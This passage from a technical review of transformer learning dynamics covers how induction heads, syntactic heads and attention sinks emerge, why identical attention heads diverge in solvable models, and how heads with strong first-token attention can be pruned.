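| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 updates |
| Previous-token attention pattern | Everything else | Similar to the unclamped model |
| First layer | Matching and copying | Drop over about 75,000 updates |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 updates |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to smooth |
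| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth |

One study concluded that three subcircuits interact. One is the previous-token head, and the other two are the parts of the induction head that match queries to keys and copy the label to the output. Earlier explanations focused on finding the right token and treated copying as easy.

The results of changing the data support this division. When the researchers added character classes, the model took longer to learn matching but not copying, and when they added labels, it took longer to learn copying but not matching. Either change delayed the full circuit. The explanation is convincing for their model, but nobody has run the same clamping experiments on a large language model.

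Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived the timing mathematically for a similar task. Their model sees $N$ pairs of items and labels, followed by one of the items, and has to give its label. They simplified a two-layer transformer and proved that its weights can move in only 19 directions during training, regardless of the model's size. In experiments, only three of these grew large, and they correspond to Singh and colleagues' three subcircuits. The parts emerge in this order:

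1. Copying comes first. Untrained attention simply averages over the context, and the right label makes up about $1/N$ of that average. Sending the average to the output therefore reduces the loss slightly, and the model learns to do so in a time proportional to $N$.
2. Matching comes second. The untrained first layer gives each label a faint trace of its own item, again of size about $1/N$. The second layer can learn to match on this trace, but its gradient is only of order $1/N^2$, so it needs a time proportional to $N^2$.
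3. Attention from each label to its item comes last. Once matching and copying work, this change reduces the loss a lot, so it follows quickly.

For long contexts, doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the circuit take about four times as long to form. In language models, however, Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts reduced the number of updates needed. The two results are compatible because longer contexts make the right token harder to find but, in ordinary training, also supply more tokens per update and more repetition. Muşat and colleagues' model learns from the entire data distribution at every step and predicts only the final label, so longer contexts make its task harder without providing these benefits.

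The proof of the timing also assumes that all weights start at zero, that only the three important parameters can change, that all inputs are orthogonal, and that the question always concerns the last pair. The predicted order probably doesn't fully carry over to language models. In the one described below, previous-token heads developed before induction heads. A likely reason is that knowing the previous token helps predict ordinary text even without induction, whereas in the artificial task it helps only with induction.

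*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer simplifications and derives formulas for the weights of an attention-only transformer early in its training on natural text. The output matrix grows in proportion to the number of steps, the value matrices in proportion to the square of that number, and the combined query and key weights roughly in proportion to its fourth power. Although the query and key weights grow by the largest factor, they start out much smaller, so the model begins to learn what to write before it learns where to attend. This agrees with the first step in Muşat and colleagues' account.

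The formulas are also the same for every layer, so differences between layers must develop later. The formulas cover only the first phase of training and don't predict when induction heads appear. Because the model has only one head per layer, they can't explain why heads in the same layer become different.

### How heads diverge

Wang and colleagues tracked every head during training in the two-layer language model where one of the two induction heads partly specialized in computer code. They measured each head's refined local learning coefficient, which indicates roughly how many independent directions in the head's weights affect the loss.

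To define it, take all the settings of a head's weights near the current one that raise the loss by less than $t$, and call the volume of this region $\text{vol}(t)$. Then halve $t$ and see how much the region shrinks:

$$\lambda=-\lim_{t\to0^+}\log_2\frac{\text{vol}(t/2)}{\text{vol}(t)}$$

Suppose a head has only two weights. If moving the first by $v_1$ raises the loss by $v_1^2$ and moving the second has no effect, halving $t$ divides the region's size by $\sqrt2$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. If moving the second by $v_2$ also adds $v_2^2$ to the loss, the region is a disk whose area halves when $t$ halves, so $\lambda=1$. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds one half to $\lambda$. Real heads have too many weights for an exact calculation, so Wang and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ by slightly disturbing each head's weights.

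The heads had similar values early in training and then diverged. Wang and colleagues grouped the heads using only the shape of each head's value curve, and the groups matched the types they had identified from the heads' behavior. These types were previous-token heads, current-token heads (which attend to the token itself), induction heads, and a large remaining group they called multigram heads. Multigram heads memorize common sequences, typically of three or four tokens, which need not be adjacent.

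The measure is closer to the length of the description that a head's behavior would need than to the head's importance. In the second layer, the heads with high values had memorized many sequences, while heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction, had low values.

Some heads changed function during training. After 8,500 steps, heads that would later become previous-token, current-token or induction heads were still helping to predict simple sequences. Head 0:7 initially helped with one set of sequences, but by the end of training it mattered mostly for closing brackets. It seems to do this partly by passing information to the second-layer head 1:5, which specializes in matching brackets. When Wang and colleagues replaced the signal from the first-layer multigram heads to 1:5 with its average, the loss on nested brackets rose.

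These estimates assume that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues therefore trust the order of the heads more than the exact values. The order is fairly credible because it matches the heads' behavior, although "multigram head" is a label for every head that fitted none of the other types.

### Syntactic heads in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied the development of syntactic heads like those Voita and colleagues found in translation models. They trained BERT with three seeds and tracked two measures. The first was how accurately the best heads' attention identifies the word that each word depends on grammatically. The second was accuracy on BLiMP, a test with pairs of similar sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The model passes an item if it scores the grammatical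 sentence higher.

The attention measure and the BLiMP score both rose sharply during a steep drop in the loss at around 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The attention measure rose first in all three runs. To test whether the first rise was necessary for the second, the researchers added a term to the training loss that penalized or rewarded strong attention between grammatically related words.

Penalizing syntactic attention throughout training prevented the jump in BLiMP score and left the model with a higher loss. Rewarding it throughout helped early in training but also produced a worse final model.

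By contrast, a model penalized for only the first 3,000 steps was better than an ordinary one after 100,000 steps, but the advantage was no longer significant with longer training. The penalized models' loss dropped sharply at about 6,000 steps, before syntactic attention appears in ordinary training. This suggests that BERT can first learn another useful strategy that normally competes with syntactic attention. Removing the penalty around the time of this drop gave the worst models, and keeping it on longer blocked syntactic attention long after the penalty ended.

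These experiments show that BERT needed syntactic attention to *learn* grammar, which ablating a finished model could not show. They are less informative about specialized heads in particular, because the penalty discourages strong attention between related words in any head. It would therefore also hinder a model that spread this work evenly over many heads. In addition, across ordinary BERT models trained with different seeds, stronger syntactic attention was not associated with better language abilities.

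### What "abrupt" means on each measure

Olsson and colleagues consider the change abrupt relative to the whole of training, because it takes up perhaps 1–2% of a large model's run. But it lasts from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, so it takes as much text as all the training before it.

Aoyama and colleagues define the emergence point as a bend in the prefix-matching curve, but the curves for other measures of the same ability bend at slightly different times. The model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence improves a little later than the prefix-matching score, because accuracy counts a prediction only when the right token ranks first. If the right token moves from last place in a vocabulary of 50,257 to second, accuracy doesn't change. The right token's average rank reflects such moves, and it improves at about the same time as the prefix-matching score.

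For BERT, Chen and colleagues date a change to the step $t$ that maximizes

$$\bigl[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\bigr]-\bigl[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\bigr],$$

where $f$ is the measure and $\Delta$ a fixed number of steps. If accuracy is 0.20, 0.22 and 0.45 at three evenly spaced checkpoints, the gain grows from 0.02 to 0.23, so the middle checkpoint scores 0.21. Every curve has a point with the highest score, including a perfectly smooth one, so the formula can date a sudden change but can't establish that there was one. The better evidence is that the jumps remain when the researchers use measures without a pass mark, or plot them against the size of the weights instead of the number of steps.

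In Singh and colleagues' model, the full circuit's loss changes abruptly, but its parts learn smoothly when trained separately. No single jump in the learning coefficient marks specialization, because the heads' curves separate over much of training.

The training data doesn't seem to contain a sudden trigger either. Chen, Luo and Pan found that the most influential passages were spread evenly over the period they studied. The induction score still rose noticeably when they ignored a random 95% of the passages. This suggests that a model makes steady progress towards induction heads while its induction score is still flat, so a flat score early in training is weak evidence that the heads aren't forming.

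## Why heads diverge or stay alike: mathematical models

The heads in a layer have the same design and read the same input, so something else must make them different. Several groups have studied what does, using attention models simple enough to solve mathematically. Their results largely agree on how heads diverge, but not on whether spare heads do any harm.

### Identical heads stay identical

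Let $w_h$ be the weights of head $h$ and $f(X;w_h)$ its output on input $X$. The layer adds up the heads' outputs, and the chain rule gives the gradient for each head:

$$y=\sum_h f(X;w_h)$$

$$\nabla_{w_h}\mathcal L=\mathbb E_X\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial f(X;w_h)}{\partial w_h}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial y}\right]$$

Each head's gradient is the product of the error signal $\partial\mathcal L/\partial y$, which is the same for all heads, and a factor that depends only on the head's own weights. Two heads with equal weights therefore receive equal gradients and remain equal. Random batches can't separate them, because both heads receive the same batch. The first difference has to come from random initial weights, or from dropout if it affects the heads differently.

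Symmetry breaking is the process by which interchangeable units, such as attention heads, become different. Real heads never start out exactly equal, so the practical question is when their small initial differences grow and when they stay small.

### The single-location model

In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) study a task in which attention has to find the one token that contains a signal.

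1. Choose $F$ hidden directions $k^*_1,\dots,k^*_F$ in a space of $D$ dimensions. They have length close to 1, are nearly perpendicular, and stay the same for all sequences.
2. For each sequence, draw $L$ tokens of random noise and pick one position at random.
3. Add the signal $\sum_f\theta_f k^*_f$ to the token at that position, with new weights $\theta_f$ for each sequence.

The model has to output the token with the signal. Each head has a single trainable vector $k_h$, and its score for a token is the dot product of $k_h$ with that token. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights $a_{h\ell}$, and the model averages the heads:

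$$\hat y=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}a_{h\ell}X_\ell$$

For large $D$, the error depends only on where the heads attend. If $\epsilon$ is the position of the signal, the error is

$$\mathbb E\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Bigl(\delta_{\ell\epsilon}-\frac1H\sum_{h}a_{h\ell}\Bigr)^2,$$

where $\delta_{\ell\epsilon}$ is 1 at the signal's position and 0 elsewhere. The error is zero only if every head puts all its attention on the right token.

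The overlap $m_{hf}=k_h\cdot k^*_f$ measures how strongly head $h$ responds to hidden direction $f$. Sagitova and colleagues show that, as $D$ grows, a small set of equations describes how the overlaps change, along with the size of the part of each head's vector that lies outside the hidden directions. They can therefore calculate how training proceeds without tracking every weight, and their results closely match simulations at $D=10{,}000$.

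The main example has two hidden directions. The first always has the same weight, $\theta_1=\sqrt2$, while the second has weight $+\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$ at random. If each head's vector has length 1, the noise in its scores has a standard deviation of 1. A head that points along the constant direction scores the right token 1.4 standard deviations above the others, on average, in every sequence. A head that points halfway between the two directions has an average advantage of 2 when the second weight is positive and 0 when it is negative, and a head tilted the other way has the reverse. Two heads can therefore gain by diverging, but each is then useless on half the sequences.

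### First together, then apart

All the overlaps start close to zero. The constant direction helps every head on every sequence, so the gradient moves all the heads towards it together. Sagitova and colleagues measure time as the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, and on this scale the length of the first phase does not depend on $D$. In their simulation with two heads, this phase took about 1 unit.

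The flipping direction averages to zero across sequences, so moving all the heads to its positive side would help on half the sequences and hurt on the other half. Moving some heads to each side reduces the loss, but the gradient in this direction is proportional to how far apart the heads already are. Their separation therefore grows exponentially from its value at random initialization.

A random vector of length 1 typically has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt D$ with any fixed direction. At $D=10{,}000$, the heads' difference therefore starts at about 0.01. Suppose it grows as

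$$\Delta(\tau)=D^{-1/2}e^{c\tau}.$$

In the simulation, the heads split at around time 10. If we count them as split when the difference between them reaches 1, that difference has grown by a factor of 100 by then, so $c=\ln(100)/10\approx0.46$. This rate is only fitted to the reported split time, but it illustrates the shape of the curve.

| Time | Difference between the heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
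| 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.10 |
| 7.5 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1.00 |

The heads look nearly identical for the first half of this period, although the difference between them grows exponentially at a constant rate throughout. With $D=1{,}000{,}000$, the difference would start at 0.001 and reach 1 at time 15. Making the initial weights ten times smaller would delay the split by 5 time units.

The time to the split is therefore of order $\log D$. Sagitova and colleagues prove this for a small average signal and small initial weights, and their simulations suggest it holds more widely. They also conjecture that the split becomes a true phase transition as $D$ grows, with the split time divided by $\log(\sqrt D/\eta)$ no longer varying between runs, where $\eta$ sets the size of the initial weights. They support this with a heuristic argument and simulations with 100 runs per setting. At realistic sizes,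 the split time still varies with the initial weights.

If real heads behaved the same way, those in wider models would diverge slightly later. Aoyama and colleagues found that model size had no significant effect on when induction heads appear. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because increasing the width from 512 to 2,048 would delay divergence by only about 22%, and forming an induction circuit involves more than heads diverging.

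### Strong directions first

Sagitova and colleagues also consider signals with no constant part, in which each $\theta_f$ varies around zero with its own variance. The heads then start to separate along each hidden direction at a rate proportional to its variance. If the variances are 8 and 2, the difference along the stronger direction initially grows four times as fast. Splitting along that direction changes the growth rate for the weaker one, so the second split need not come exactly four times as late. The heads still split along the stronger direction first, and the loss falls in stages. Heads diverged in a similar way in Wang, Hoogland and colleagues' small language model.

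Ordinary softmax heads each learn a combination of directions rather than a single direction. With two directions and four heads, the heads settle on (+,+), (+,−), (−,+) and (−,−). Three directions give eight combinations. If this carries over to language models, some heads will respond to mixtures of features even when the features are simple and independent.

The model can also produce duplicate heads that all work. If eight heads spread evenly over four combinations, each combination gets two. The initial split is often uneven because it depends on the random starting weights, but Sagitova and colleagues saw misplaced heads switch sides later in training and even out the numbers.

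### A softmax head cannot switch off

A softmax head has to distribute attention weights that add up to one, even when it has found nothing relevant. Suppose a sequence has five tokens and a strong signal, and two heads respond to opposite versions of the signal. Head A puts all its attention on the right token. Head B scores that token very low and spreads its attention evenly over the other four. The average is 0.5 on the right token and 0.125 on each of the others, so the error is

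$$(1-0.5)^2+4\times0.125^2\approx0.31.$$

The error would be zero if head B could contribute nothing and the model rescaled head A's output to compensate. Sagitova and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a signal and its exact opposite can both occur with appreciable probability, softmax attention's error stays above some positive value, whatever the heads' weights. Learning a fixed output weight for each head does not solve the problem, because head B is useless on this sequence but essential on one with the opposite signal.

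They compare two alternatives. "Softmax-1" adds an extra term to the denominator, so a head's attention weights can add up to less than one:

$$a_{h\ell}=\frac{v\,e^{s_{h\ell}}}{e^{b_h}+\sum_{\ell'}e^{s_{h\ell'}}}$$

Here $s_{h\ell}$ is head $h$'s score for token $\ell$, and $b_h$ and $v$ are learned. A head contributes almost nothing if all its scores are well below $b_h$. The error of softmax-1 can approach zero as the signal becomes very strong.

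The second alternative, "Bayes-softmax", uses one denominator for all the heads. The total weight on token $\ell$ is

$$\frac{\sum_h e^{s_{h\ell}+b_h}}{\sum_{\ell'}\sum_{h'}e^{s_{h'\ell'}+b_{h'}}}.$$

With Bayes-softmax attention, a head with high scores can outweigh the others. For signals that take a finite number of values, this method reaches the lowest error any method could achieve, provided there is one head for each value. Its heads also tend to learn single directions instead of combinations. When the signals were handwritten digits, each softmax head learned a blend of digits, while the Bayes-softmax heads learned distinct ones. How cleanly heads specialize therefore depends on how the model normalizes attention, as well as on the data.

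Softmax does not always do badly. In the example with a constant and a flipping direction, all the heads can respond positively to both versions of the signal, and softmax performs about as well as softmax-1. Real transformers also have value and output weights that can filter out irrelevant tokens. The single-location model excludes this by having noise in every direction and copying tokens unchanged, so it probably exaggerates the cost of a head that has nothing to do. (Gates and attention sinks give real heads other ways to contribute little.)

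Heads that add noise can still be redundant in a pruning test. Sagitova and colleagues trained eight heads on signals with four hidden directions, then removed heads one at a time and rescaled the output. They could remove about four heads, roughly the number of heads minus the number of directions, without much loss. Removing more did more damage to the models with softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax, which relied more on each remaining head.

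### Spare heads in in-context regression

Surplus heads are harmless for in-context regression. Each prompt contains example inputs and outputs from a new random linear function, followed by one more input whose output the model has to estimate. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a version with several tasks in each prompt, where each task's output depends on its own part of the input.

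For a given task, head $h$ has an attention strength $\omega_h$, which determines how much more it attends to examples similar to the new input, and an output weight $\mu_h$. All heads start with the same small attention strength but different output weights. Mark the head with the largest initial output weight by a star. Early in training, its lead over any other head follows approximately

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\omega_\star}{\omega_h}\propto\mu_\star-\mu_h,\qquad
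\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\mu_\star}{\mu_h}\propto\omega_\star-\omega_h.$$

A larger output weight makes a head's attention strength grow faster, which makes its output weight grow faster. The initial lead therefore grows slowly at first and then rapidly, and the loss drops when the leading head takes over the task. By the end, that head solves the task as well as one softmax head can. The other heads' attention strengths for the task stay near their starting values, and their output weights shrink to nearly zero.

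If there are more heads than tasks, the spare heads become idle and could be pruned. With as many heads as tasks, the trained model's error is about the best single head's error divided by the number of heads. Which head handles which task depends only on the initial weights, so the same tasks could end up in different heads with another seed.

The proof assumes that, at the start of training, each head's query and key weights are equal, the weights line up with the boundaries between tasks, and one head has a clear lead on each task. Real initial weights have none of these properties. The researchers partly justify the alignment by showing that the best weights for a single head have the same structure, but this does not show that training would reach those weights from an ordinary random start.

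*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) gives more evidence that extra heads need not change what a model computes. Softmax models with two, three and four heads all learned the same predictor, a sum of two estimates that weight the examples by their similarity to the new input. This predictor needs at least one head that contributes positively and one that contributes negatively. With three or more heads, some can be "dummy heads" that do neither, and one appeared in the four-head model.

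Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied in-context regression with linear attention, which omits the softmax. In Sagitova and colleagues' summary, the heads align one after another with the main directions in which the inputs vary, and surplus components eventually do no harm. This supports the idea of learning in stages, but the stages may depend on how researchers write the model. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues found markedly different learning curves when they merged the query and key weights into one matrix. Theorists often merge them to simplify the mathematics, which evidently can change how the model learns even though it doesn't change what the model can compute.

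The two kinds of task probably give different results for spare heads because they differ in when a head is needed. In the regression task, every prompt contains all the tasks, so a head that is unnecessary on one prompt is unnecessary on all of them, and training can set its output weight to zero. In the single-location task, a head may be essential on one sequence and add noise on the next. Language seems closer to the second case, since an induction head, for example, is useful only when something repeats. But a head in a language model has more ways to keep its output small than a head in the single-location model.

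### How much data specialization needs

In ordinary training, the model sees more data as it makes more updates, so either could explain why a head appears late. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two by training small BERT models, with four layers of eight heads, on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens. They trained every model for 10,000 updates and used five seeds per dataset size.

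Like Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, they measured how accurately attention picks out grammatically related words, but they used only the best head. Accuracy rose sharply over a certain range of dataset sizes. Models with too little data overfitted early and did not show the sudden improvement during training. The results come from the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out text, which could have biased the comparison because models trained on small datasets reach that checkpoint sooner. But the accuracy of the models that developed syntactic heads stayed high after the rise, so the choice of checkpoint probably doesn't explain the pattern. The checkpoint and the learning rate do affect the exact dataset size at which the heads appear.

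The experiment is better evidence that syntactic heads need enough data to form than that heads need enough data to diverge, because the score uses only the best head. A model with eight identical syntactic heads would score as well as a model with only one.

The researchers then looked for an exact threshold in the single-location model by finding the weights that minimize the loss on $N$ training sequences plus a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. The result depends on the ratio $\alpha=N/D$, the number of sequences per dimension. In the example with a flipping direction, two heads behave identically below a critical ratio and move to opposite sides above it. This change is a phase transition because the test error develops a true kink at the critical ratio as $N$ and $D$ grow together. The calculation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which has not been rigorously justified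 for this problem, but simulations with $D$ in the thousands agree with its predictions.

When the penalty is small, there is a third possibility between these two, in which the heads become different only in directions unrelated to the signal. Each head fits different accidents of the training sequences. Their overlaps with the hidden directions remain equal, so the difference does not help them find the flipping signal in new sequences. Catteau and colleagues conclude that distinct attention patterns alone do not show that heads have specialized in a useful way. Testing the heads on held-out data would show whether their differences are useful. The problem is probably more serious for models trained many times on a small dataset than for language models trained on most of their text only a few times.

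When there are several directions of different strengths, each has its own threshold, and the heads find the weaker ones only with more data. The same order appeared in small transformers trained on artificial sequences in which the next token depended on three groups of earlier positions. As the dataset grew, the models used more of the groups, starting with the most important. In BERT, however, the four most common grammatical relations all emerged at about the same dataset size. Either the model learned them together, or their thresholds were too close to tell apart.

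There is also a mathematical link between the thresholds in data and time. Let $C$ measure how strongly the expected loss pushes heads away from zero along the strongest direction. With a large penalty, the data push with strength $\alpha C$ and the penalty pulls back with strength $\lambda$, so the heads begin to specialize when

$$\alpha C>\lambda.$$

If $C$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 3, for example, the heads need more than 6 sequences per dimension to split. When the model trains on fresh data without a penalty, $C$ also sets the exponential growth rate, so the time to the split is about $\log(\sqrt D/\eta)/C$. An abrupt change during training can therefore reflect the same property of the loss as a threshold in dataset size. This correspondence is exact only for large penalties and very small initial weights.

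### Very wide heads and very many heads

The models discussed so far have a small, fixed number of heads. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan, 2024) analyzes full transformers as they become very large and finds that the result depends on which part grows.

In the first case, the number of heads stays fixed while the dimension of their queries and keys, $d_k$, becomes very large. Standard attention divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, but some training recipes divide by $d_k$ instead. At the start of training, the dot product of a random query and key is typically about $\sqrt{d_k}$ in size, so the standard rule gives scores of about 1 for any $d_k$. Dividing by $d_k$ gives scores of about 0.125 when $d_k=64$ and 0.03 when $d_k=1{,}024$, so the initial differences between heads vanish as $d_k$ grows. Bordelon and colleagues show that in this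 limit all the heads in a layer follow identical paths during training, and the layer does no more than a single head could.

They tested this on image transformers with 16 heads per layer. As $d_k$ increased, the heads' attention became more alike when they divided by $d_k$ but stayed diverse under the standard rule. But the standard rule has no stable limit under ordinary gradient descent, because the gradients eventually grow without bound, so the theory can't describe infinitely wide heads that remain diverse.

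In the second case, the number of heads increases while the length of the queries and keys stays fixed, and the heads remain different throughout training. Each head follows its own random path, but together they form a stable distribution, so the layer's total output becomes predictable even though each head's role remains unpredictable. This is closer to how language models usually grow. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer and GPT-2 XL has 25, but both use queries and keys of length 64.

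Bordelon and colleagues also trained small language models. Increasing $d_k$ improved the loss substantially more under the standard rule than when they divided by $d_k$, as you would expect if diverse heads are useful. They used Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, but their exact theory covers only ordinary gradient descent.

The convergence of wide heads seems to conflict with the single-location model, in which heads eventually split however large $D$ is, probably because Bordelon and colleagues hold the number of updates fixed as the model grows. Heads in the single-location model also look identical at any fixed time if $D$ is large enough, because they take time of order $\log D$ to split. Wide heads that are alike after a short run might therefore diverge in a longer one.

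### What the models predict for real heads

The predictions below are only as good as the simplifications behind them.

| Model | Main simplifications | Prediction for real models |
|---|---|---|
| Sagitova and colleagues | One layer, one vector per head, fixed average of heads, tokens copied unchanged | Heads share an easy function first, then split, with strong patterns before weak ones |
| Catteau and colleagues | The same layer, trained to the minimum of a penalized loss | Rarer or weaker patterns need more data before heads specialize in them |
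| Chen, Sheen and colleagues | One layer, unlimited data, specially aligned initial weights | One head takes over each task and surplus heads become idle |
| Bordelon and colleagues | Infinite size, fixed number of updates, ordinary gradient descent | Adding heads preserves diversity, while widening them may reduce it |

The third prediction conflicts with the clearest experiment on duplicate heads. In Singh and colleagues' two-layer model, the weaker induction heads kept working alongside the strongest one. The single-location model explains such copies more naturally, because several heads can learn the same combination of directions. But it has no equivalent of a backup head, since each head's attention depends only on the input and its own vector. Explaining backup heads would require a solvable model with at least two layers, in which later heads can respond to the outputs of earlier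 ones.

Researchers could test the pruning result further by training otherwise identical models on text datasets of equal size but different variety, then pruning them without retraining. If the number of removable heads is roughly the number of heads minus the number of distinct patterns in the data, models trained on more varied text should have fewer removable heads.

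## Why some heads attend to the first token and contribute little

In the single-location model, a softmax head adds noise to the output when it finds nothing relevant. Heads in real language models mostly avoid this by attending to a token that contributes almost nothing, usually the first one in the text. Many heads therefore look idle, but some become active on certain inputs.

### How a head can add almost nothing

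A softmax head's attention weights must add up to one, but its output can still be small if most of the weight falls on a token whose value vector has a small norm.

Suppose a head's value vector has length 0.05 for the first token and length 1 for every other token. If the head gives the first token 95% of its attention, that token contributes a vector of length 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The other tokens together contribute at most 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so the output has length at most 0.0975. If the head gave all its attention to any one of the other tokens, the output would have length 1.

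Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token's key and value vectors in Llama-3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys still get high scores because they point in a direction close to that of most queries, but its short values add little to the head's output. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it, and because it can attend only to itself, so its own vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text.

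Gu and colleagues also gave each head in a small model an extra key that belonged to no token, with its value fixed at zero. After training, 73% of the heads gave this key more than 30% of their attention on average, and no head gave the first token more than 30%. The loss was about the same as in an ordinary model. This is good evidence that a sink doesn't have to carry any information.

An attention pattern alone doesn't show that a head contributes little, however, because the first token's value may not be short. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved a simple bound. If a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on a sink $s$, its output has length at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$, then

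$$\lVert v_s\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.05$, $\delta=0.1$ and $V=1$, the sink's value vector can be at most 0.16 long. If it is longer, the head is adding something. In image models, Fesser and colleagues found some sinks with very short values and others with values of ordinary length, which add roughly the same vector to every token. Removing the contribution of the second kind changed the model's final representations considerably more than removing that of the first. They did not run these tests on language models.

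### When sinks form in training

In the small models that Gu and colleagues trained, sinks appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, or 1 to 2 billion tokens. A lower learning rate delayed them, and they did not appear when the researchers cut the training data enough. Sinks appeared later in OLMo 1B, where Xu found that heads attending mainly to the first token became common long after induction heads. The two studies used different models and thresholds, so their timings aren't directly comparable.

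Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, explain the process with an artificial language. After most tokens, the next token depends only on the current one, so the MLP can predict it without attention. After three "trigger" tokens, the next token is a copy of the one before the trigger, which requires attention. A one-layer model with a single head learned to attend to the previous token at triggers and to the first token everywhere else. The sink then grew stronger in a loop:

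1. Where the MLP already predicts well, values from ordinary tokens only disturb the prediction. Training therefore shifts attention to the first token.
2. Once the first token gets most of the attention, its own value causes most of the remaining disturbance, so training shrinks that value.
3. A smaller value makes the first token an even better place for unneeded attention.

Guo and colleagues proved that if the first token's value is small and constant, the token's attention score grows like $\tfrac12\log t$ with training time $t$, so ten times as much training adds about 1.15 to the score. The proof assumes that the model has already learned the rest of the task. In their experiments, the sink kept growing after the model had learned both parts of the task almost perfectly, which suggests that good predictions don't require a strong sink.

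A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed a similar sequence during training. In layer 24, combined attention to the first token and to periods quickly rose above 90%, and those tokens' value vectors shrank between 10,000 and 100,000 updates. These measurements come from a single two-sentence prompt, so they support the explanation but don't show how general it is.

### Do sinks limit the mixing of information?

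Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks also benefit the model as a whole. Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too many rounds of mixing can make the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart, which they call over-mixing. Heads that attend mostly to a token with a short value vector mix in very little, which slows over-mixing.

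Their mathematical argument bounds how much a small change to one token can affect another token's final vector. The bound is a sum over all the paths information can take through the layers, in which each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it. Ignoring a constant factor, a path with a weight of 0.2 in each of three layers contributes 0.008. If sinks reduce each weight to 0.02, the path contributes 0.000008. More layers and longer texts create more paths, so larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks.

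Both predictions fit the data. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent at a context of 128 tokens and much more common at longer ones. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with more than 80% of their attention on the first token was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. (These shares depend heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 30% and short texts, Gu and colleagues counted 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B.)

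They also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best". The effect spread much further through the model when they removed the special token that normally starts the text. This is weaker evidence, because removing that token can disrupt a model in other ways. In one of their own models, trained with the token always in first position, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

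The over-mixing argument is plausible, but the larger Llama models could also have more sinks because more of their heads have narrow functions that most texts don't require. Gu and colleagues found that sinks clearly increased with size in only one of the five model families they compared. Sinks also can't be the only way to limit mixing, since models without them can work about as well.

### Pruning the heads with the strongest sinks

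If heads that attend to the first token contribute little, it should be possible to remove them. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* tests this on Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. It scores each head by its average attention to the first token on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Removing any one high-scoring head barely changed MMLU accuracy, whereas removing low-scoring heads had more varied effects and sometimes lowered it. The researchers then left the first and last layers intact and removed the highest-scoring heads together by setting their output weights to zero, without retraining or rescaling. The table compares the method's average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests with that of Wanda-SP, which ranks components by their weights and activations.

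| Model | Intact | 12.5% pruned, sink score | 12.5% pruned, Wanda-SP | 25% pruned, sink score | 25% pruned, Wanda-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8% | 64.1% | 59.4% | 62.4% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 66.9% | 64.7% | 63.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9% | 64.3% | 61.8% | 60.2% | 56.5% |

The sink score clearly does better here, and it may also explain why later layers are often easier to prune. High scores were concentrated in those layers, where removing a head had almost no effect on average. The researchers suggest that the model's interpretation of the text is largely settled by then, so many heads have nothing to add and attend to the first token.

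They did not test this explanation directly, and one result counts against it. When they removed whole layers from Llama-3.1-8B, choosing layers by sink score gave an average accuracy of 39.0%, while removing the latest layers (except the last) gave 42.6%. Some of Llama's early layers also had high sink scores, but removing heads there sometimes did harm. Depth seems to matter for reasons that the sink score doesn't capture.

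The results are also much worse on tasks where the model has to write out an answer. With 12.5% of heads pruned, Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K's math problems fell from 86.1% to 31.7%, although its multiple-choice average hardly changed. Gemma-3-12B's score fell much less, from 71.5% to 66.7%. Small errors can build up over a long answer, which may explain part of Qwen's drop. Some of the removed heads may also have been idle on multiple-choice questions but active during calculation.

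Attention to the first token is a useful sign of redundancy, as *Garbage Attention* argues, but it isn't sufficient on its own. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that handle several kinds of media, found that removing some heads with high sink scores improved performance, while removing others with similarly high scores reduced it.

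### Always idle or active on rare inputs

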